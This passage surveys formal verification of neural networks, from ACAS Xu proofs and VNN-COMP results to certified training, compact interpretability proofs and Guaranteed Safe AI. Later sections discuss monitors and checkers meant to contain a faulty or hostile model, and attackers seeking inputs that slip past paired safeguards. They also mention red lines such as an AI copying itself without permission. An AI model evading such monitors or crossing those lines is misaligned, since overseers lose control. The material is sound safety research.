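Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score. The developers used a separate network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft would lose safe vertical separation.

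*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks after training. At the time, existing tools could handle only much smaller networks, for example ones with 10 to 20 hidden units. The paper also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex at first allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after the tool had split about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

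| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time for answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 11 hours |
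| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

*The evaluation also included three other properties, each proved for one network.*

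The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score if the previous advice was to turn. As with some of the discrepancies at Darlington, someone had to decide whether the program or the specification was wrong.

These properties cover selected situations, and none requires a network to match the original table everywhere. In this respect the work resembles Microsoft's checks of driver rules more than a proof of functional correctness. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers.

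By 2025, three competition tools could each answer all 186 questions in a standard set about these networks, within 116 seconds per question. Their results matched, with 139 properties holding and 47 failing. The original attempts had taken from seconds to days, and some had never finished. Graphics processors don't account for all of the improvement, because one of the three tools, nnenum, ran without one.

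### What the tools can prove about larger networks

The competition organisers set the same questions for every tool and run them all on rented computers of equal cost. In 2025, the winner was α,β-CROWN, which automatically searches for good slopes such as α in the example above. Its results give an idea of what was then possible:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
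| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Two image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN answered every question about it. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Some of the VGG16 questions allowed only one pixel to change, while the transformer questions allowed every pixel to change slightly. Transformers also use attention, which multiplies values that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound with linear functions than ReLU is.

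The transformer questions were deliberately difficult. The team that wrote them removed images for which a simple method could prove robustness or an attack could find a counterexample. The tools had 100 seconds for each remaining question. The team simplified the transformers to make proofs feasible, using only two or three layers and replacing one of the usual components. Both networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

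A robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so the 17 proofs about VGG16 do not extend to any other photograph. They are bounded in much the same way as a CBMC proof for buffers of up to eight bytes. Other competition questions cover a network's behaviour across its whole permitted range. One set is about whether small control systems stay within safety limits in every state. These networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve properties and found violations of the other six.

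The 2026 competition had 3,618 questions about 553 networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The largest network was still VGG16, from a set of questions written in 2022. The organisers introduced a new specification language that can describe several networks or several runs of the same one. This is needed to state, for example, that raising an input never lowers the output, because that property compares two runs. The proof of secrecy for the voting system sElect similarly had to compare two elections.

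α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a two-person team at Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8. AI agents can therefore produce competitive verification tools for neural networks, although nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

### How far to trust a reported proof

Competition results also show why the verification tool belongs to the trusted base. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN's developers supplied SoundnessBench, a set of questions in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. Any reported proof therefore probably indicates a bug in the tool. The tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported 12 and 18 proofs, respectively. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 questions, but its developers had written the questions.

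Tools also disagreed about the classifiers for 100 classes. A tool called NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two contradicted each other on at least 19 properties. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain some of its claims.

The number of errors depends on how the organisers handle rounding. They found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded differently. When they required a counterexample to work exactly on their own computers, they counted five wrong or unsupported answers by NeuralSAT, two by CORA and none by NNV. When they allowed a difference of one millionth, the counts rose to 17 for NeuralSAT, 20 for CORA and 19 for NNV. They counted none for α,β-CROWN under either rule.

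In 2026 the organisers tried a compromise in which a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, but its output could miss the required value by up to 0.0001. They gave full points for such a near miss but did not use it to penalise another tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this does not solve the underlying problem, because most tools reason about exact numbers while real networks run on rounded ones.

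A better safeguard would be for each tool to produce a proof that an independent program can check, as Isabelle and Rocq do. Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

### Training a network for proof

A common form of certified training uses intervals. Suppose a classifier scores an image 4 for the correct label, "3", and 2.5 for "8". Ordinary training would count this as a success. But suppose the interval bounds over all permitted changes to the image are 2 to 6 for "3" and 1 to 4 for "8". In the worst case these bounds allow, "3" scores 2 and "8" scores 4, so "3" loses by 2.

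Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) adjusts the parameters to improve this worst case. Once the lower bound for "3" is above the upper bounds for all the other labels, the interval calculation proves, without splitting, that the classifier is robust for that image. But because the network has to satisfy the loose bounds as well as fit the examples, it may classify ordinary images less accurately.

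Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, instead tried to reduce the number of units that an exact verifier has to split into cases. They call a unit stable for a given image if no permitted change to the image switches it between active and inactive. Only unstable units need splitting, so a network with 1,000 units, 100 of them unstable, is likely to be much easier to verify than one with 200 unstable units.

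If *l* and *u* are the lower and upper bounds on a unit's value before ReLU, Xiao and colleagues add this penalty during training:

−tanh(1 + *u* × *l*)

If both bounds have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is negative. For example, bounds of 1 and 3 give a penalty of almost −1. If the bounds are −2 and 2, the unit may switch between on and off, and the penalty is almost +1. Training reduces the total penalty, which pushes units toward being always on or always off.

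They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured provable accuracy, the share of test images for which a tool could prove within a time limit that the classifier gives the right answer despite any permitted change. Each row below adds a technique to the one above it:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Provable accuracy | Average solving time per image |
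|---|---|---|---|
| Train on images altered by an attack | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalise the total size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| Set very small weights to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 seconds |
| Simplify units that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| Penalise unstable units | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 seconds |

*The tool had an hour per image for the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others.*

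The complete method lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point and cut the solving time by a factor of roughly 6,000. Most of the speedup came from making the weights sparse (setting many of them to zero or close to it), which leaves the tool fewer variables to process.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how often the last two networks in the table withstood a strong attack, and the rates were almost identical, at 95.12% and 95.13%. The penalty on unstable units therefore made the network easier to verify but not noticeably harder to attack. The seL4 team's restrictions on its C code similarly made correct code easier to prove.

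Ordinary accuracy fell further on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the penalty raised provable accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. A certified-training method by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev reached 35.2% provable and 54.2% ordinary accuracy, although it was tested with slightly smaller pixel changes and on only 500 images.

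A network produced by certified training can also be harder to verify with methods other than the one it was trained for. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which one team's proof method was much less effective on a network trained for another team's method. Xiao and colleagues designed their own technique to help any exact verifier, and tested it with one such verifier.

Researchers have since developed methods that sacrifice less ordinary accuracy. SABR calculates bounds for smaller boxes around images that an attack has altered, and MTL-IBP combines interval bounds with training against attacks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares the methods by their best trade-offs between ordinary and provable accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP accounted for all the best trade-offs. In another setting, the best method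 depended on how much ordinary accuracy the owner would give up for guarantees, with plain IBP best when accuracy mattered more and the newer methods best when guarantees did.

### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

The methods so far calculate bounds without needing to know how a network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how by reverse-engineering the network's internal calculations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested whether such an explanation could make a proof shorter, using small transformers trained to return the largest number in a list.

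As a simplified example, suppose the list has four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, and running the model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but the proof is very long.

Now suppose that researchers discover how the model works: it gives most of its attention to the largest number, then copies that number to the output. Each number *q* has an attention score *s*(*q*), and the weight it receives is proportional to *e*^*s*(*q*). If every number scores at least 5 higher than the number below it, the largest number in any list receives a weight of at least

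*w* = 1/(1 + 3*e*⁻⁵) ≈ 0.98.

Suppose also that full attention to the largest number favours the right answer over any other by at least *c*, and that full attention to a smaller number favours a wrong answer by at most *d*. The model is then right whenever

*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *d*,

which is true if *d* is less than about 49 times *c*. To find *c* and *d*, a program has to look only at how strongly each of the 64 numbers supports each of the 64 possible answers. Together with the attention scores, that makes 4,160 values, instead of nearly 17 million runs of the model.

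The shorter proof may give a weaker result. Suppose 40 and 41 have the same attention score, while the other gaps are still at least 5. The argument then fails for some lists whose largest number is 41. There are 42⁴ − 41⁴ = 285,935 lists with that maximum, about 1.7% of the total. Counting all of these as errors keeps the proof short and guarantees an accuracy of at least 98.3%. Running the model on each of them gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof longer.

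Gross and colleagues constructed proofs using different amounts of knowledge about their models. They found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better makes shorter proofs possible, and that the tightness of the resulting bound can indicate how faithful an explanation is. A false explanation can make the guarantee weak or useless, but it cannot make it false, because the proof checks every claim it uses against the model's parameters.

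The main obstacle is "compounding structureless errors." An explanation rarely accounts for every parameter exactly, and the remainder may have no pattern that a proof can use. If ten remainders can each shift a result by up to 1, the proof has to allow for a shift of 10, even though independent shifts in random directions would typically add up to only about 3. In a model with many layers, later calculations can magnify these allowances until the bound becomes useless.

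Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might accept an estimate for typical cases instead of a worst-case guarantee. Such an estimate could be useful, but it would not be a proof in the sense that applies to seL4 or xv6.

Their transformers had one layer and left out feed-forward layers and normalisation, which are standard in practical language models. The proofs did not reveal anything fundamentally new about how the models worked, and the researchers could not greatly shorten the part about what attention copies to the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists further work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a good explanation should be accurate enough to give a tight bound and simple enough to give a short proof.

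### Transformers trained to be easier to understand

Reverse-engineering is difficult partly because one weight in an ordinary transformer can contribute to many behaviours. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid this by training language models in which most weights are exactly zero. They then looked for circuits, small parts of a model that are enough for a particular task.

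For the simple tasks the researchers tested, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about as well. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the model uses the circuit for the task, and that the circuit isn't just a part that could do the same job.

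*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines nonzero weights one at a time. The researchers tested a sparse model trained on computer code, two models trained on simple stories, one of them sparse, and, for comparison, an ordinary language model, Pythia-70m. They could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the ordinary ones. They also report explanations for a large fraction of all the weights, but that figure includes the zeros, which need no explanation.

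These papers support their explanations with experiments, not proofs. A circuit can work on every example tested and still fail on another input. Sparse models could be better starting points for compact proofs, because a proof about a smaller circuit has fewer parts to cover. Xiao and colleagues had already found that sparse weights make robustness proofs much faster, though they studied image classifiers.

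Gao and colleagues also experimented with applying sparsity to an existing model. They train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that convert internal values between the two models. The combined system must still predict text well when some layers come from each model. The bridges might help researchers explain the original model, but a proof about the sparse model would carry over only if researchers could also prove a limit on how much the two models differ. The same requirement applies in regression verification when a clean prototype stands in for legacy code.

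### What has been proved about language models

The competition questions closest to a chatbot come from a set called safeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts the sentences into two classes. One network recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other identifies medical questions. Each has one hidden layer of 128 units and about 4,000 parameters.

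For each selected sentence, the benchmark's developers generated variations with the same meaning, such as misspellings and paraphrases. They converted these to numbers and found the smallest box containing them all. A tool then had to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the right class. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these properties and found violations of the other 647.

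These proofs cover the 4,000-parameter classifier but not the language model in front of it. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a violation does not always mean that a user could cause an error.

None of these papers or competition reports proves a property of a frontier language model's behaviour. The compact proofs concern one-layer transformers on a toy task, and the sparse language models have been explained, but nothing has been proved about what they will write. The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, whereas the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

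A robustness proof needs a precise set of permitted changes and a correct label. Chatbots are hard to verify partly because of their size, and partly because nobody has written an equally precise specification of what makes an answer honest or harmless. Researchers disagree about how much this limits the role of proof in AI safety.

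## Whether the lessons of legacy code apply to trained AI systems

A comparison between trained networks and legacy code suggests an argument about how developers should build AI systems:

- Developers train a network without a full specification and without a structure that suits proof, much as programmers wrote most old software.
- Proving something about such a program afterwards is much harder than building it to be proved.
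- Developers should therefore build any AI system that needs guarantees with the proof in mind from the start.

The comparison with legacy code is the author's own, but several researchers argue for a similar conclusion. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) calls the phrase "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap", because it assumes that "AI systems are given to us" and that safety researchers must then repair them. He thinks repairing them is as hopeless as trying to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe, and wants systems that are "safe by construction". London Futurists titled a podcast interview with him *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*.

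Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to the full argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They accept that people can generate code first and prove it later, but write that "it is often better to create the code and the proof together". They expect that powerful systems with proofs "will generally not be neural networks", since the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Sanjit Seshia and colleagues listed correct-by-construction design methods as one of the field's five main challenges.

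*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4 and the HACMS programme as encouraging precedents, and suggests that AI designs would be easier to verify if they were built from separate components with their own guarantees. It quotes a description of HACMS as "clean-slate", but engineers on the HACMS helicopter project also moved existing software onto seL4 in stages, so the programme is as much evidence for isolating old code as for starting again.

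In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework that only partly fits the argument. It has a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. But the researchers are "agnostic" about how developers made the AI. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works if the verifier can show that the AI's outputs meet the specification.

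### Exact calculations without known reasons

In one respect, a neural network is easier to verify than C code. One pass through a typical network involves no pointers or interrupts, and a verifier can write the whole calculation as a formula. The VFiasco team, by contrast, had to work out what C++ programs mean before it could prove anything about a kernel.

A network's result still depends on how the computer rounds, as the verification competitions showed. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, so even the order of the additions matters. A chatbot also runs its network repeatedly, perhaps thousands of times. After each run it chooses a piece of text and adds it to the conversation, and it may call other programs along the way.

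Developers train neural networks toward a precise goal. A language model, for example, first learns to predict the next piece of text, and its developers can state exactly how they score the predictions. But this score is more like a legacy program's test suite than a specification, because it measures average performance on examples and does not define what the model must never do.

The missing reasons are a more serious problem. Function names and comments in legacy code preserve some of the programmers' reasoning, and a programmer may still be available to explain the rest, as Kaashoek was for xv6. No programmer wrote a network's parameters, so there is no one to ask for the reasons behind them. Tegmark and Omohundro are optimistic because researchers can inspect every parameter and internal value, and have found recurring circuits in language models. However, the PikeOS team could read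 every line of its kernel and still struggled to learn what the code was for.

Verifying a trained network is probably harder than the comparison with legacy code suggests. Someone verifying old C code can reasonably expect to find invariants, but nobody knows whether a large language model has any that would imply good behaviour. A network's good behaviour may have no short explanation. It may depend on thousands of small effects that happen to add up correctly on the inputs people have tried.

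### Retraining a network, or replacing it with code

The evidence that existing code is harder to verify than code written with proof in mind is strongest for full functional correctness. Microsoft and Amazon proved narrower properties of existing code with modest effort, and AI agents verified xv6 with few changes to its code. For neural networks, experiments with certified training support designing them to be verified from the start, at least for robustness.

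A developer can restructure a neural network by changing the training objective and retraining, while the owner of an old kernel has to rewrite code by hand. Retraining takes little computing power for a small image classifier, but it can take an enormous amount for a large language model, and nobody knows how much ability the model would lose. Retraining can also change almost every parameter at once, so little of an earlier proof may survive, whereas most of seL4's proof survived each change to the kernel.

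Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and replace the network with conventional software. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well. Training works by calculating how a small change in each parameter affects the error, which is impossible for most ordinary code. But once a network has found a good algorithm, they see no reason why conventional software should run it less efficiently. An AI could write this software directly, or a second AI could study the trained network and extract the algorithm.

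In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool turned what it had learned into Python code. His group then used Dafny, the language of Amazon's authorization engine, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He calls this a toy example.

The proof is about the new program, so nothing had to be proved about the network. As at Amazon, the old system is replaced, here with the network as a source of ideas for the new one. But addition has a specification, and nobody has a comparable one for translating a novel or holding a conversation. Nobody knows whether a compact algorithm for these tasks exists, either. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI might need at least human-level general intelligence to convert all its own knowledge into code, in which case the method could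 arrive too late.

### "Harmless" has no specification

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why it is hard to formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world and the person who receives it. The same dose of a medicine may help one patient and endanger another. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. People also disagree about whether advice in borderline cases is harmful.

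A developer might choose something easier to measure than harm, such as the absence of certain words. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal use can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. A chatbot that never answers would also satisfy a specification that only forbids harm.

Building a system from scratch does not solve these problems. The designers of a new chatbot would still have to define "harmful" before they could use the definition in their design. PikeOS lacked a precise specification, but SYSGO's engineers could say what a system call should return. People disagree about what harmlessness means, partly because they disagree about what they want.

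Russell accepts that "safe is too general a property to define". He instead proposes "red lines", a short list of things that an AI system must not do, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to prove that their systems cannot cross these lines. This is a smaller task than proving general safety, just as checking Microsoft's driver rules is a smaller task than proving functional correctness. But the rules for a spinlock refer only to the driver's own calls. Whether a login attempt is a break-in depends on whether the computer's owner gave permission, which cannot be determined from the bytes that the AI sends.

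Another approach is to specify the whole system instead of the network. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, but an engineer can define a collision by the positions of the car and the person. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Seshia's group with this idea. The specification is clear, but a proof must then relate the camera images to where people really are, so much of the difficulty lies in the world model instead.

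### Proofs about the physical world

A world model is an environment model on a much larger scale. Microsoft's researchers struggled to write an accurate model of the Windows kernel, even though they could read its source code. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone can write an accurate model of biology or human behaviour.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the approach's supporters, identifies two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats that worry people are physical. He discusses the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, where engineers used formal verification to look for faults in the design of the landing computer, but the proof did not cover the landing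 itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in such missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

He then considers a machine that makes DNA and carries a proof that its products are harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. A simulation of the body would also need accurate starting data. Scientists who mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

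This objection is convincing against a proof that an unfamiliar DNA sequence is harmless, but weaker against one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the proof only has to cover how the machine compares strings of letters, and it needs no simulation of a human body. The machine's hardware still needs protection, and the list will omit pathogens that nobody has discovered.

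Supporters also reply that the approach does not depend on certainty. Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's description of it as promising a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro do promise systems that provably cannot lie, escape or invent biological weapons.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how uncertainty would enter the guarantee. Suppose someone proves a system safe for *n* steps, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system stays safe in reality is then at least

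(1 − ε)*ⁿ*.

With 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is equally valid in both cases. Someone has to estimate ε, probably from experiments, and that estimate is open to the same doubts as other safety tests.

A world model can also allow for ignorance of what people will do by including every behaviour they might choose. For a car, the model might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 10 metres per second. Even with this cautious assumption, a car can still drive safely on an open road. The method works badly for conversation, because almost no sentence is provably safe if the model allows that people may believe and act on anything they read. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write such a model of human psychology, and another calls the idea that useful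 ones are feasible "risible".

The supporters' broadest reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit beliefs are easier to check, but they can still be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on today's physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is accurate enough for ordinary conditions, but concede that physics alone cannot predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

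Tegmark and Omohundro use a theorem of Gödel's to argue that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. Even where this holds, a proof that exists may be far too long for anyone to find. A proof also covers only the system as modelled, so an attacker may exploit something the model leaves out, such as a fault in a chip.

### Leaving the model unproved and checking its output

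The owner of an AI system can verify a small program that checks the network's outputs instead of reasoning about the network itself. SeKVM, a hypervisor that doesn't use AI, already works this way. Its unverified part selects a page of memory, and its verified core checks the page before a guest can use it.

Let *M* be any AI model and *x* its input. If the checker rejects the model's output *M*(*x*), the system uses a simple fallback *F*(*x*) instead. To guarantee a requirement *S*, the verifier proves two facts:

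- If the checker accepts an output *y* for the input *x*, then *S*(*x*, *y*) is true.
- *S*(*x*, *F*(*x*)) is true for every input *x*.

Everything the system releases then satisfies *S*, because it is either an output that the checker accepted or the fallback. Neither fact depends on *M*, so the guarantee holds even if the model is faulty or hostile. On Line 14, for example, an AI could propose how far a train may go. The checker would accept the proposal only if every section up to that point is free, and would otherwise tell the train to stay where it is.

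Checking an AI system's output, rather than verifying the system itself, works especially well when the output is a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python, and Rocq checked the xv6 agents' proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having a language model translate programs from C to Rust and then proving that each translation behaves like the original. The code's owner would not have to trust the translator, though such proofs are still hard for most programs.

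Physical systems need a world model as well. Imagine a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. A monitor decides every tenth of a second whether the AI may keep control, and the fallback is to brake. The car can speed up or slow down by at most 5 metres per second each second. In the worst case the AI accelerates until the next check:

| Stage | Distance |
|---|---|
| The AI accelerates for 0.1 seconds, to 20.5 m/s | 2.025 m |
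| The car brakes from 20.5 m/s to a stop | 20.5² ÷ (2 × 5) = 42.025 m |
| Total | 44.05 m |

If the obstacle is closer than 44.05 metres, the monitor must brake immediately. It need not account for how the AI makes decisions, but it depends on the brakes, the road and the sensors. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 metres per second each second, braking from 20.5 metres per second would take about 105 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle despite the proof. The fallback is also harder to design for an aircraft, which cannot simply stop.

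Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that also check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, with a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. Such monitoring can be useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions such as a dry road. A monitor can detect when they fail, but it must do so early enough for the backup to act. One of the sceptical commenters supports such monitoring but goes too far in saying that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

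Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes the same combination of main controller, monitor and backup. It also proposes certificates that make some proofs about a neural controller easier to check. One kind is a function *B* of the system's state with three properties:

- *B* is at most 0 in every starting state.
- *B* is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
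- If *B* is at most 0, it is still at most 0 after the next step.

By induction, "*B* is at most 0" is an invariant, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. An AI can search for *B*, and a smaller, trusted program can check the three properties. Checking the third property still requires reasoning about the network and the machine it controls, but only one step at a time.

The obstacle to verifying a chatbot is the requirement *S*, because a checker for harmful advice would probably be another neural network with no proof of its own. Two independent safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss only one in 10,000. But similar networks may share weaknesses, and an attacker will look for inputs that get past both. A proved kernel can control which files and network connections an AI program may use, but it cannot check whether a permitted message will mislead its reader.

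Software poses a similar problem. One commenter on Dickson's article, who strongly favours programs that carry proofs, describes a program that triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet by sending it a series of ordinary requests. A verifier can prove which requests the program will send, but proving that they harm nobody would require knowledge of every system that might receive them.

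### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The largest project described here to test these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, the first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to use frontier AI in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" to enforce mathematical safety guarantees. Successful demonstrations were meant to help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

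ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple stopped the competition for an £18 million machine-learning project shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the project was meant to develop would soon appear anyway. The money went to tools for modelling and proof.

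The programme then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the first round finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A checker around an openly available model gives no protection against people who run the model without it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

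Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on tools that let many AI agents produce verified software, with cybersecurity as the first application. It is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple suggested, as one demonstration, a firewall proved correct for the connections that control power grids and water systems. Such software is arguably similar to seL4, and people know how to write down its requirements. Critics also view this work favourably. Hatfield-Dodds says he is broadly a fan of using AI to develop verified software, but insists that it does not replace research on making AI systems themselves safe.

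ARIA's change of direction is weak evidence against the gatekeeper idea as engineering, because ARIA dropped the demonstration before anyone had carried it out, but it is stronger evidence about timing. Ammann still lists several of the critics' problems as open, including how an outsider can know that a proof refers to the system in front of them. She also expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions, which is where the xv6 researchers found their agents' most misleading mistake.

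On 4 September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. The first deadline is 31 October. The teams will work in eight-week cycles and must state which kinds of attack their proofs cover. A separate partner will try to break each finished system.
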